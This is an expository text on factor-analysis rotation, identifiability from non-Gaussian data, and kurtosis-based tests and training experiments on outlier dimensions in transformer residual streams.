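Thurstone's wording of the second criterion requires k linearly independent rows of loadings, which Rohe and Zeng point out is impossible. The version here follows *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025).

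The number of zeros matters because an analyst can always produce some. With three factors, the analyst can tilt an axis until it is perpendicular to any two chosen tests, which gives both tests zero loadings on it. If the study has 20 tests whose arrows point in random directions, about two of the remaining 18 will also have loadings within 0.1 of zero. An analyst who tries many positions for the axis will find somewhat more, but is very unlikely to find a dozen by chance.

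Thurstone used plots to judge whether data had simple structure. When he plotted the tests on two factors at a time, simple structure appeared as two "radial streaks" along the axes, with few points between them. He contrasted this with points spread evenly inside a circle, which leave one "unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Some data have no preferred axes, and a careful analyst should be able to detect this.

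The rule also builds in an assumption about the mind. A general factor affects every test, so its column has no zeros and fails the second criterion. Demanding simple structure at this level therefore excludes Spearman's factor before anyone looks at the data. Ertel (2013), in *Factor analysis*, goes further and calls the principle "erroneous from the beginning". Thurstone would have to argue that most tests leave some abilities unused, which is plausible for vocabulary and mazes but is an empirical hypothesis about minds.

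### Varimax

Thurstone rotated axes by hand and judged the result by eye. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published a formula, varimax, that a computer could maximize. For p tests, with λᵢⱼ as the loading of test i on factor j, the quantity is

V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)² ]

The bracket is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a factor has some strong loadings and some near zero, and small when all its loadings are similar in size. In the four-test example, the general and contrast columns together score 0.006, while the verbal and spatial columns score 0.186, the highest score any right-angled rotation of that table can reach.

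A computer removes personal judgement from the rotation but not from the choice of formula. Quartimax, an older relative, simply adds up the fourth powers of all the loadings. Take four tests that each load 0.8 on a general factor, with contrast loadings of 0.3 for two of them and −0.3 for the other two. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two separate abilities with loadings of 0.78 and 0.35. The formulas disagree about which description is simpler:

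| Formula | General and contrast | Two separate abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Varimax | 0 | 0.12 |
| Quartimax | 1.67 | 1.53 |

The general factor adds nothing to the criterion that varimax maximises, because all its loadings are equal. When an analyst reports that "the rotation" produced separate abilities, the separation may therefore be a result of using varimax.

Fukasaku and colleagues show that this choice doesn't matter if some rotation leaves every test with a loading on just one factor, because varimax, quartimax and the other members of their family all select that rotation. Such a rotation exists only if the tests fall into groups whose arrows are parallel within a group and perpendicular between groups, so tests in different groups cannot be positively correlated. The methods are not guaranteed to select a rotation that achieves only Thurstone's looser pattern. In Fukasaku and colleagues'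 simulations, quartimax produced more interpretable loadings than varimax, although varimax is the default in many statistical packages.

These objections apply to treating a high score as proof of real factors, not to varimax itself. Rohe and Zeng have since proved that varimax can recover the true factors under certain statistical conditions.

### Boxes with known dimensions

The true factors behind human abilities are unknown, so Thurstone also tested his method on boxes, whose dimensions are known. In the 1947 textbook he took 20 boxes and computed 20 quantities from their length, width and height, such as the square of a dimension, its logarithm, or the sum of two squared dimensions. Three factors accounted for the correlations. None of them matched a dimension of the boxes until he rotated them to simple structure, after which they corresponded to length, width and height.

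This shows that rotation can turn uninterpretable axes into the ones that generated the data. But Thurstone had chosen the measurements. Several depended on only one dimension, so they had zero loadings on the other two, which is the pattern his method was designed to find.

Other researchers factor-analysed bottles, balls and cups of coffee. John Overall listed many of these exercises in his 1964 note on the scientific status of factors. *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) used boxes again, this time for satire. Its fictional analyst, Tom Swift, records 11 properties of each of 63 solid metal boxes, including volume, weight, surface area and cost per pound. Five of these properties (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six.

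Following common practice, Swift keeps only factors that account for more variance than a single measurement would, and rotates them while keeping them at right angles to each other. The three remaining factors account for 90.7 percent of the variance, and Swift names them compactness, intensity and shortness. Density and cost per pound both load on "intensity", although one is a physical property and the other a price. With four factors, Swift gets thickness, width and length as separate factors, but density and cost still load on the same one. Armstrong remarks that the four-factor version seems reasonable only to a reader who already knows the answer. When Swift adds nine more properties of the metals, he gets five factors with names like "impressiveness" and "transference".

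Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame six mistakes by Swift rather than factor analysis itself. He used principal components, which mix each measurement's noise into the factors, and chose how many to keep by a poor rule of thumb. He insisted on right-angled axes, counted only loadings above an arbitrary cutoff of 0.7, and relied on a single measurement for one of his components. Several of his measurements also violated the model's assumption that factors add together. Volume, for example, is the product of three dimensions.

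The criticism of right-angled axes applies especially well here because Armstrong generated the boxes so that width was never less than thickness and length never less than width. This makes the three dimensions correlated, so a method that requires uncorrelated factors could not represent them accurately.

According to Preacher and MacCallum, factor analysis can produce clear and meaningful results when researchers make careful decisions. They also report that published studies still routinely combined three of Swift's choices, a combination its users nicknamed "Little Jiffy". Armstrong's example is therefore fairly good evidence against much of the factor analysis that psychologists published, though weak evidence against the method used well. Together with Thurstone's boxes, it suggests that finding the underlying causes depends on the measurements as much as on the rotation. The axes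 are easy to find when each measurement depends on only a few causes, but measurements that mix the causes can yield factors that are misleading even though they fit the data well.

### Gould, Carroll and reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought the dispute to a wide public in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, the error of treating an abstraction as a thing. Gould argued that Spearman's general factor could not be an object in the head, because it depended on where the axes were placed and vanished when Thurstone rotated them for the same data. He criticised Thurstone for the same error, because Thurstone had come to treat his own rotated factors as real abilities. Thomson had reached a similar view decades earlier, and Tredoux quotes him as calling the general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

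In the four-test example, rotation removes the column of general loadings but not the positive correlations among all four tests, which were Spearman's original evidence. If the axes follow the clusters, these correlations reappear as the correlation of 0.35 between verbal and spatial ability. Applying factor analysis to the abilities themselves can then produce a general factor again at this second level. Thurstone (1944), in *Second-order factors*, suggested that such factors might reconcile the rival theories of intelligence, provided that the tests showed simple structure.

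The psychologist John Carroll defended a general factor of this kind. In 1993 he published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets, in which narrower abilities correlated with one another and a general factor sat above them. In a 1995 review of Gould's book, he argued that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis, because a factor can be a source of differences between people without being a physical thing. Carroll's defence answers the claim that rotation abolishes the general factor, but it is weaker against Thomson, because overlapping small causes could also make broad abilities correlate.

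### Standards for accepting a factor

Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, showed how easily people find meaning in factors. They analysed random numbers presented as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. Nine factors accounted for 71 percent of the variance, and they had no trouble giving these factors names such as "sincerity", "social distance" and "reliability". They also surveyed 46 published factor analyses and found that 30 included no check of reliability, and 21 of those 30 included no check of validity either.

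Their simplest remedy for small studies was to generate many random datasets with the same number of people and variables, run the same analysis on each, and see whether the real data did better. Comparing a language model's axes with randomly rotated ones follows the same logic. The comparison is fair only if the researcher repeats every step that involved a choice, as de Varda and colleagues did by searching again for the best-matching axis after each rotation.

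When more data are available, Armstrong and Soelberg recommend splitting the sample, analysing each half separately and correlating the loadings. The stricter equivalent for a language model's coordinates is to train a second model from a different random start, because new prompts to the same model can show only that its own axes are stable. But a misleading analysis can also be repeatable. Swift would probably find "compactness" again in a new shipment of boxes made by the same rules.

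Tests on data with known causes, such as Thurstone's boxes and Thomson's dice, are therefore important because they let a researcher compare the factors with what produced the data. A success supports the method only for similar data, so researchers who validate a method on a small artificial network still have to argue that large models resemble it. Armstrong and Soelberg also ask analysts to write down the structure they expect before running the analysis, which makes it harder to rationalize whatever comes out.

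Finally, a factor should help explain something outside the data it came from. Armstrong and Soelberg suggest naming in advance at least one outcome that the factors should predict. In his presidential address, Thurstone had proposed a causal test by training people in one ability and measuring how much their other abilities improved. Psychologists could attempt this only indirectly, through months of practice and teaching, but interpretability researchers can change a coordinate while the model runs and check whether the model still refuses requests.

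## When data can and cannot fix the axes

Both pairs of axes in the four-test example imply the same correlations, so the correlations can't show which pair is right. But a table of scores contains more information than its correlations, which depend only on averages of products of two scores. If the factors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), this extra information doesn't help, because means, variances and correlations determine a Gaussian completely. If the factors are non-Gaussian and independent of one another, the data can single out one set of axes.

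### Maxwell's theorem

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For two independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability density at the point (x, y) is

(1/√(2π)) e^(−x²/2) × (1/√(2π)) e^(−y²/2) = (1/2π) e^(−(x² + y²)/2)

If x and y are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, their joint density depends only on x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, so the points form a round cloud. After any rotation the cloud looks the same, and the new coordinates are again independent Gaussians. More data cannot identify the original axes, because a larger sample only gives a more accurate estimate of the same round distribution.

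Maxwell's theorem states that if X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) has independent entries, and QX has the same distribution as X for every rotation Q, then every entry of X is Gaussian, with mean 0 and the same variance. Roughly, independence makes the density a product, f(x)f(y), while rotation invariance makes it a function of the sum x² + y², and only exponentials turn sums into products. The theorem needs independence. Points spread evenly around a circle also have the same distribution after every rotation, but their coordinates are dependent, because x determines y up to its sign.

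The theorem guarantees only that some rotation will change a non-Gaussian cloud, not that a single set of axes fits. Forré (2026) proves the stronger statement in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. If a vector is a weighted mixture of independent non-Gaussian sources, its distribution determines the direction along which each source enters, up to the order, signs and scales of the sources. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that this fails with as few as two Gaussian sources, because an analyst can rotate them within the plane they share without changing the distribution.

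### Turning two sparse sources

A simple way to see a non-Gaussian cloud change is to measure its kurtosis,

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

which is 3 for a Gaussian. Take two independent sources that are each 0 in 90 percent of cases and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability. Each source has an average square of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and an average fourth power of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so its kurtosis is 10 and its excess kurtosis is 7.

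Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first new coordinate is (x + y)/√2. In 18 percent of cases exactly one source is active, and the new coordinate is √5 or −√5, with fourth power 25. In 0.5 percent of cases both are active with the same sign, which gives a fourth power of 400. Otherwise the coordinate is 0. The average square is still 1, but the average fourth power is

0.18 × 25 + 0.005 × 400 = 6.5

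Mixing two sources at 45 degrees, each with excess kurtosis 7, lowers the excess kurtosis to 3.5. This follows from a general rule that Forré gives for independent sources with variance 1 and weights whose squares sum to 1. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is the sum of the sources' own values, each multiplied by the fourth power of its weight. At 45 degrees both weights are 1/√2, whose fourth power is 1/4, so the sum is 7/4 + 7/4 = 3.5.

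| Angle of the turned axes | Excess kurtosis on each axis |
|---|---|
| 0° | 7 |
| 15° | 6.1 |
| 30° | 4.4 |
| 45° | 3.5 |

The turned coordinates are still uncorrelated, so an analyst could not detect the turn from correlations alone. But they are no longer independent, because the second is 0 whenever the first is at its maximum of √20.

A direction looks more Gaussian as it mixes more independent sources. If each source has an excess kurtosis of 7, a direction that mixes k of them equally has an excess kurtosis of 7/k, which for a thousand sources is 0.007, close to the Gaussian value of 0. An analyst can therefore search for the original sources by finding the directions that look least Gaussian.

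### What varimax can recover

Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax carries out such a search. Their model describes a table A with n rows and d columns, such as students and exam questions, whose average values are

E(A | Z, Y) = ZBYᵀ

Z lists each student's values on k factors, Y lists each question's loadings, and the k × k matrix B connects the two. The assumptions are that the students are independent draws from one population, that the k factors are independent of one another, and that each factor has variance 1 and kurtosis above 3. The variance assumption does not restrict the model, because B can absorb any rescaling of the factors.

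The method begins with principal component analysis, which finds the k uncorrelated coordinates that best approximate the table. In a large table these are the true factors, shifted to have mean zero and rotated by an unknown amount. Varimax is meant to undo the rotation. All the principal components have the same sum of squares, so the second term in Kaiser's formula is constant and varimax maximizes the sum of fourth powers, the same quantity that fell when the axes turned away from the two sparse sources.

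Rohe and Zeng show that only the true axes, up to order and sign, maximize the criterion when it is averaged over the possible factor values. They also show that every row of the estimated factors converges to its true value as the table gains both rows and columns. However, their error bound shrinks slowly. For a table of zeros and ones, halving it requires about 18 times as many ones per row, ignoring logarithmic terms.

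Rohe and Zeng interpret the "radial streaks" that Thurstone looked for in his plots as visible evidence that the factors are not Gaussian, and hence that the data have axes to find. In the example with two sparse sources, 81 percent of the points are at the origin, 18 percent lie along one axis or the other, and 1 percent lie elsewhere. The round cloud that left Thurstone unconvinced is the Gaussian case. Rohe and Zeng support their interpretation with a theorem: any variable with a finite fourth moment that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above the Gaussian value of 3.

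Thurstone's preference for zeros therefore has a statistical justification that he lacked, but only where the theorem's assumptions hold. If verbal and spatial ability are independent and Gaussian, people's scores on them cannot settle the dispute with Spearman. An analyst could instead apply the theorem to the loadings, treating the tests as random draws. The loadings would then have to be heavy-tailed, which again relies on Thurstone's assumption that most tests use only a few abilities.

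### Where the assumptions fail

Varimax can select the wrong axes even when the data determine the right ones. A uniformly distributed source has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Rotating two such sources by 45 degrees raises this to −0.6, so varimax selects the rotated axes. Forré's theorem still applies because the sources are not Gaussian, but the analyst would have to minimize the sum of fourth powers instead of maximizing it.

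The sign of the excess kurtosis can depend on which data the researcher collects. Suppose that the activation along some direction in a chat model is 1 on harmful requests and 0 on all others. Its excess kurtosis is about 95 in a sample with 1 percent harmful requests, and −2, the lowest possible value, in a test set that is half harmful. Varimax would tend to rotate an axis towards this direction in the first sample and away from it in the second, although the model is the same.

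Independence is also a strong assumption. Rohe and Zeng applied their method to citations among 22,688 academic journals and found a factor for medicine and one for molecular and cell biology. Many journals scored highly on both, so the two factors overlap in a way that the theorem rules out. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) gives conditions for fixing the factors even when they are correlated, and these conditions do not depend on varimax or any other rotation formula.

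The convergence theorem is little help for small tables. Fukasaku and colleagues used exact algebra to find every point where the varimax criterion levels off, for simulated tables of nine tests and three factors. Some of these points had more loadings near zero than the maximum did, and some were not even local maxima. Software usually came close to the true maximum, so poor optimization does not explain the difference. The rotation with the highest varimax score may not be the easiest to read.

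Cape (2024), in *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction*, adds a way to quantify the error in varimax estimates for random networks in which every member belongs to one hidden group and the groups determine how likely two members are to be linked. In large networks of this kind, the estimate for a member is approximately Gaussian around the correct position. The factors themselves are far from Gaussian, since each one is a yes-or-no record of membership.

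Fixing the rotation does not remove the uncertainty about individual factor scores that Peeters describes, unless the number of columns also grows, as it does in Rohe and Zeng's theorem.

Assumptions about the loadings can identify axes even when the factors are Gaussian. In *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) assume that each measurement depends on at most one hidden variable, as when the air pressure at a place reflects the weather pattern of a single region. They prove that this recovers the hidden variables up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) similarly argues for varimax when the table records language models' answers to test questions, because each question should draw on only a few capabilities. In both cases, the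 credibility of the axes depends on the credibility of the assumption about the measurements.

### The kurtosis test for a residual stream

Rohe and Zeng compute the kurtosis of one factor across many people. Elhage and colleagues test the residual stream by computing kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token's vector, then averaging the result over many tokens.

Their argument starts with a standard way to draw a random direction, which is to draw one Gaussian number per coordinate and divide the resulting vector by its length. All directions are equally likely because the Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. If every feature points in a direction drawn this way, the token's vector is a weighted sum of these random directions. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so the vector's coordinates should have a kurtosis of 3.

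The expected kurtosis of a random direction in D dimensions is slightly below 3, at 3D/(D + 2) if one ignores the small correction for the mean. For the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, which has 1,280 coordinates, this is 2.995. The same formula holds for any fixed vector after a random rotation. The value of almost exactly 3 that they found after rotating the residual stream therefore confirms that the measurement works, but any model would have given much the same result.

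A kurtosis well above 3 on the native axes is evidence that they differ from random axes, but a kurtosis of 3 is much weaker evidence that they do not, as two hypothetical models show.

If every coordinate of a model carries its own feature, and the features are independent Gaussians with equal variance, each coordinate has a kurtosis of 3 even though the features line up perfectly with the axes. By Maxwell's theorem, the activations have the same distribution in every rotated basis, so no other statistic of the activations could reveal the alignment either. To detect it, a researcher would need labels for the features, or experiments that change one coordinate at a time. Elhage and colleagues doubt that this case is common, because they expect many features to be inactive most of the time.

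In the other model, each coordinate is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise a or −a. The average square is a²/3 and the average fourth power is a⁴/3, so the kurtosis is again exactly 3. The axes are still easy to find without kurtosis, because most coordinates are exactly zero in the native basis and almost none would be after a random rotation. Forré uses this three-valued distribution to show that a kurtosis of 3 does not imply a Gaussian.

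### One large coordinate

The test can also exaggerate how special a basis is. Suppose that 999 coordinates of a vector are standard Gaussian draws and the remaining one equals 60. The mean is small enough to ignore, which leaves

average square: (999 × 1 + 60²) / 1000 ≈ 4.6

average fourth power: (999 × 3 + 60⁴) / 1000 ≈ 12,963

kurtosis: 12,963 / 4.6² ≈ 613

Without the large coordinate, the kurtosis is 3. The other 999 axes are no different from random ones, but averaging over the whole vector makes the basis look extraordinary. If all 1,000 coordinates instead carried independent sparse features like those in the 45-degree example, every axis would have its own feature, yet the kurtosis would be only about 10.

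The size of the kurtosis therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many axes are special. Recomputing it without the few largest coordinates would distinguish the two cases, because it would drop to 3 in the first and stay near 10 in the second. Tracking each coordinate across tokens would also show whether it varies. A coordinate that equals 60 on every token can't distinguish one text from another.

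### Given axes and crowded spaces

The factor-analysis results apply only partly to transformers. A language model already has axes, so the researcher asks whether they are special rather than where to place them.

The native coordinates also correspond to the tests in factor analysis rather than the factors. If a token's vector is a sum of features, each multiplied by its direction, then the features are the factors and the entries of their directions are the loadings. Identifying a feature in Rohe and Zeng's sense means finding its direction, which may have sizeable entries on hundreds of coordinates. The direction lines up with a native axis only if nearly all of its squared length falls on one coordinate.

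Superposition further limits any method that only rotates the axes, because no rotation can give every feature its own axis when there are more features than dimensions. In the pentagon from the toy model, no two of the five features are at right angles, so two perpendicular axes can line up with at most one of them.

The data may determine the directions of features even when there are more features than dimensions. Forré's theorem covers this case, provided that the features are independent and non-Gaussian and that no two lie along the same line. But a linear formula cannot then recover the strength of every feature from the vector, because there are more unknowns than coordinates. The theorem also assumes that the distribution is known exactly, and features of natural language are often not independent. For example, a text in French is more likely than other texts to mention Paris.

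### Identified axes and meaningful ones

An axis that the data single out may not represent anything of interest. Rohe and Zeng also analysed the words in 144,136 abstracts that mention factor analysis, and extracted 50 factors. They interpreted seven as research methods and 32 as subject areas, but classed the other 11 as artefacts and anomalies. In an earlier version of their paper, they analysed 300,000 newspaper articles and discarded 12 of the 50 leading principal components because a handful of articles dominated each. A few extreme values are enough to produce heavy tails, whether they come from a real topic or from a few odd documents.

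The axes also depend on how many the analyst asks for. With ten factors, leading statistics journals scored highest on a computing and engineering factor and on an economics factor, while the *Annals of Probability* fell under mathematics. With 50 factors, all these journals belonged to a single probability and statistics factor, and with 100, that factor split in two. Each version makes sense, and Rohe and Zeng argue that no single number of factors is correct.

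Naming the journal factors required information that was not in the citation table, namely which words were common in the titles of the journals that scored highly on each factor. We need similar outside evidence before we can say that a heavy-tailed coordinate in a language model represents harmfulness or refusal.

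## Training experiments that change the normalization or the optimizer

Based on the algebra, the two main possible causes of the heavy tails on a transformer's native axes are Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, and the gains that normalization applies to single coordinates. The algebra doesn't show how much either contributes in practice, so researchers have trained models that differ in one ingredient and compared the kurtosis of their activations.

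### Giving the stream and the weights different axes

Elhage and colleagues ran about 131,000 tokens through their 200-million-parameter model and counted the coordinates that had any value with an absolute value above 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. Coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest across many inputs are called outlier dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues first made the normalization commute with every rotation by dropping LayerNorm's mean subtraction and using one shared gain. The model trained just as well, and the tails of its activations were as heavy as before or slightly heavier, so the researchers ruled out normalization as the cause of the heavy tails.

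They then placed a fixed random rotation R between the residual stream and every block. Each block received xR instead of x, and the model rotated the block's output z back to zRᵀ before adding it to the stream. The rotation does not limit what the model can compute, because the weight matrices next to R can absorb it. But the stream and the weights now use different axes, and Adam keeps its running averages in the axes of the weights.

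The loss was essentially the same as the ordinary model's. The kurtosis was almost exactly 3 on the stream's own axes, but on the axes of the weights the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. This is the expected result if Adam causes the heavy tails. Rounding in the stream is a poor explanation, because the model adds up the stream in axes that have no heavy tails.

In a third model, every read and every write had its own random rotation, so coordinate 412 in one layer corresponded to a mixture of all the next layer's coordinates. The loss again hardly changed, but this time the tails nearly vanished on the blocks' axes too, apart from small ones in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues infer that the layers produce outliers jointly. Each layer has only a small effect alone, but when all layers share the same axes, each can add to a coordinate that the others have already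 enlarged.

A transformer can therefore learn equally well without special axes in its residual stream. The evidence that Adam creates these axes was still indirect, because Elhage and colleagues had ruled out other causes but had not trained a model with another optimizer.

### Replacing Adam

A more direct test is to train the same model with gradient descent instead of Adam. In a model of 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under gradient descent with momentum. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the difference does not come from one model having learned less.

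Kaul and colleagues compared five optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, using a single shared gain throughout. They trained the gradient descent models eight times longer than the others to help them converge. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
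| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp scales each weight's step by its recent squared gradients, like Adam, but keeps no running average of the gradient. That scaling is evidently enough to produce heavy tails. OrthoAdam also scales adaptively, but in randomly rotated axes, and the tails disappear with almost no increase in perplexity. The choice of axes therefore matters more than whether the optimizer scales its steps.

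These models also had a modified attention block. Normally, an attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see, and a head that finds nothing relevant tends to put most of it on the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the formula, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. In longer runs at the same size, they tested this change and OrthoAdam separately:

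| Model | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary attention | 515 | 142 |
| Adam, modified attention | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary attention | 446 | 20 |
| OrthoAdam, modified attention | 10 | 7 |

The outliers on later tokens depend mostly on the optimizer. The extreme values on the first token, a type of massive activation, also depend on attention, and removing most of them required changing both the optimizer and attention. A single kurtosis for the whole model would not show this difference. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, making both changes reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token and from 352 to 3.0 on later ones, without worsening perplexity.

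He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's rule in rotated axes. SOAP computes its rotation from the gradients and updates it during training, whereas OrthoAdam uses a fixed random rotation. In models with 130 million parameters, SOAP greatly reduced the outliers. Applying the same kind of rotation to AdaFactor, another optimizer that scales each weight's update separately, also greatly reduced them.

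Smaller adjustments to Adam also helped. He and colleagues lowered the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003, or raised the constant ε in Adam's denominator, which evens out the step sizes of different weights. Both reduced the outliers. Another version of their paper, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), analyses how single updates increase kurtosis. If a step with learning rate η changes an activation x by ηu, its fourth power becomes

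(x + ηu)⁴ = x⁴ + 4ηx³u + 6η²x²u² + …

He and colleagues find that terms in η² and higher powers, where η is the learning rate, drive most of the growth. Halving η and taking twice as many steps would leave the total contribution of the η term about the same but halve that of the η² term. This helps explain why a lower learning rate can reduce outliers without slowing learning much.

### Whether normalization contributes

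Elhage and colleagues found that changing the normalization made no difference, while other experiments found that it made a large one. Much of the conflict disappears in Kaul and colleagues' comparison of three kinds of normalization under two optimizers, all with the modified attention:

| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230 | 381 |
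| RMSNorm, one shared gain | 140 | 3.0 |

Adam's preference for the native axes and separate gains can each produce heavy tails without the other, so removing only one is not enough to prevent them. Elhage and colleagues changed the normalization only under Adam, so their result shows that outliers can arise without separate gains, but does not rule out gains as another cause. Kaul and colleagues call the optimizer the primary cause, but their table supports that only for models with a shared gain.

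When He et al. removed the gains entirely, however, the model trained with AdamW developed the most severe outliers of the normalized models they compared. They then removed the normalization itself. To keep training stable, they scaled down each block's output before adding it to the stream and separately controlled the size of the attention scores. At 1.2 billion parameters, this design matched the standard one's perplexity of 13.9 and had far smaller outliers, even though both were trained with AdamW.

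These numbers need care, because He and colleagues define kurtosis differently. Elhage and Kaul and their colleagues compute it within each token's vector. He and colleagues first compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over many tokens, sⱼ, and then compare the D sizes with one another:

kurtosis of sizes = average of sⱼ⁴ / (average of sⱼ²)²

The kurtosis of sizes equals 1 if all coordinates have the same size, and D, the number of coordinates, if all but one are zero. If every token had one huge value, but on a different coordinate each time, the ordinary kurtosis would be high while the kurtosis of sizes would be close to 1. After a random rotation, the expected kurtosis of sizes lies between 1 and about 3, depending on how similar the tokens' vectors are. Values above 3 are therefore a sign of special axes, but a value of 3 does not mean the same thing as in the other papers.

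On this measure, models with 125 million parameters gave the following results at the same learning rate:

| Design | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Without normalization of the stream | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing either the design or the optimizer helps, and changing both helps most. SOAP with LayerNorm still gives 5.1, more than random axes should, so some preference for the native axes probably remains. The value of 1.2 could easily come from a stream with no special axes. Dropout also acts on single coordinates, but it was not responsible in these models, since removing it from the LayerNorm model raised the kurtosis of sizes from 25.6 to 46.7.

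It may seem odd that normalization without gains contributes to outliers, since it treats all directions alike. He and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how similar different tokens' vectors become. If every vector has length √D, their identity amounts to

kurtosis of sizes + C = D × average squared cosine between tokens' vectors

where C is a non-negative term that measures how strongly different coordinates vary together. A rotation does not change the angles between tokens, so the right side is the same in any axes. The kurtosis of sizes and C can trade off, however, because rotating the stream moves structure from single coordinates into combinations of them.

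If normalization leads training to solutions in which tokens' vectors point in similar directions, the right side grows. This allows large outliers, and an optimizer that favours the native axes can put much of the increase into the kurtosis. In the 1.2-billion-parameter LayerNorm model, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar vectors, with an average cosine that peaked above 0.8 and a kurtosis of sizes above 1,000. This is a correlation, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the increase could have gone into C instead. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

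### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues combined three changes in a model with 1.4 billion parameters: Muon for most of the weights, RMSNorm with one shared gain, and trainable projections next to the embedding table and the output matrix, which Adam still trained. Their abstract describes a training run on 1 trillion tokens and reports an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. But both numbers come from shorter runs on 100 billion tokens, in which they also tested partial combinations of the changes.

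To interpret a number like 1,818, it helps to know how large it could be. If only one of D coordinates is nonzero, with value a, the average square is a²/D and the average fourth power is a⁴/D, so the kurtosis is about

(a⁴/D) / (a²/D)² = D

The kurtosis of one token's vector can therefore be at most roughly the width of the model. Park and colleagues' plots show about 2,000 coordinates, and 2,048 is a common width for models of this size. If their Adam model has that width, its kurtosis is about nine-tenths of the maximum.

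Kurtosis can also be converted into f, the fraction of a vector's squared length that one coordinate would hold if the others looked Gaussian. For a vector with D coordinates, the kurtosis is then about Df² + 3(1 − f)². The last column below gives the value of f that would produce each result in a model with 2,048 coordinates. Real vectors may have several outliers, so these values are rough.

| Configuration | Excess kurtosis | Equivalent share on one coordinate |
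|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 94% |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 88% |
| The same, plus projections | 703 | 59% |
| Muon for embeddings too | 361 | 42% |
| Muon with Adam for embeddings, plus shared gain | 67 | 18% |
| The same, plus shared gain and projections | 0.04 | below 1% |

Replacing Adam with Muon for most weights had little effect on its own. Extending Muon to the embeddings had a much larger effect, which fits the concern that the embedding table can introduce a preference for certain axes into the stream. The shared gain was the most effective single addition to Muon, but excess kurtosis remained at 67 until the projections also removed the embeddings' influence. As in Kaul and colleagues' table, several factors can each sustain outliers, so the effect of removing one depends on which others remain.

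The ablations do not isolate Muon's own contribution, because Park and colleagues did not test Adam with a shared gain or with all the other changes. Kaul and colleagues measured a maximum kurtosis of 140 for Adam with a shared gain, which suggests that these changes would not have been enough without Muon. But their model was a tenth the size of Park and colleagues' model, and maximum kurtosis grows with width.

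It is also unclear what the kurtosis figures measure. Park and colleagues' formula does not specify whether they computed kurtosis within each token's vector or pooled values from many tokens, and the model's width is the maximum possible kurtosis only in the first case. Their plots show the inputs to attention and feed-forward blocks rather than the residual stream. If they measured kurtosis after normalization, separate gains would have affected the result directly by enlarging some coordinates relative to others, which a shared gain cannot do, in addition to any effect on training. The drop from 1,575 to 67 may therefore overstate how much the stream itself changed.

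In the 1-trillion-token run, excess kurtosis stayed low throughout. The finished model averaged 44.4 on ten benchmarks, slightly below the 45.9 of an Adam model trained on the same data. When Park and colleagues rounded weights and activations to four bits, the finished model scored 35.7 and the Adam model scored 26.5. Outliers are therefore not essential to a capable model of this size.

### Suppressing large values directly

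It is also possible to remove outliers without changing the optimizer or the normalization. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, add a penalty to the training loss, equal to a small constant times the average of

(|a| / 3)⁴

over all values a that the layers pass on in the stream. A value of 1.5 adds 0.06 to this average before division by the number of values, and a value of 30 adds 10,000. In a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the largest activation from 32,889 to 19 and improved perplexity from 13.84 to 12.39. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, it kept the largest value at 20 or below.

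Liang and colleagues argue that extreme values come from the weights rather than the text. They fed random noise to a trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and still found values above 1,000, whereas real text produced none above 10 in an untrained copy. The trained weights can evidently produce outliers without meaningful input. But the model learned those weights from text, so the experiment does not rule out that language helped form them.

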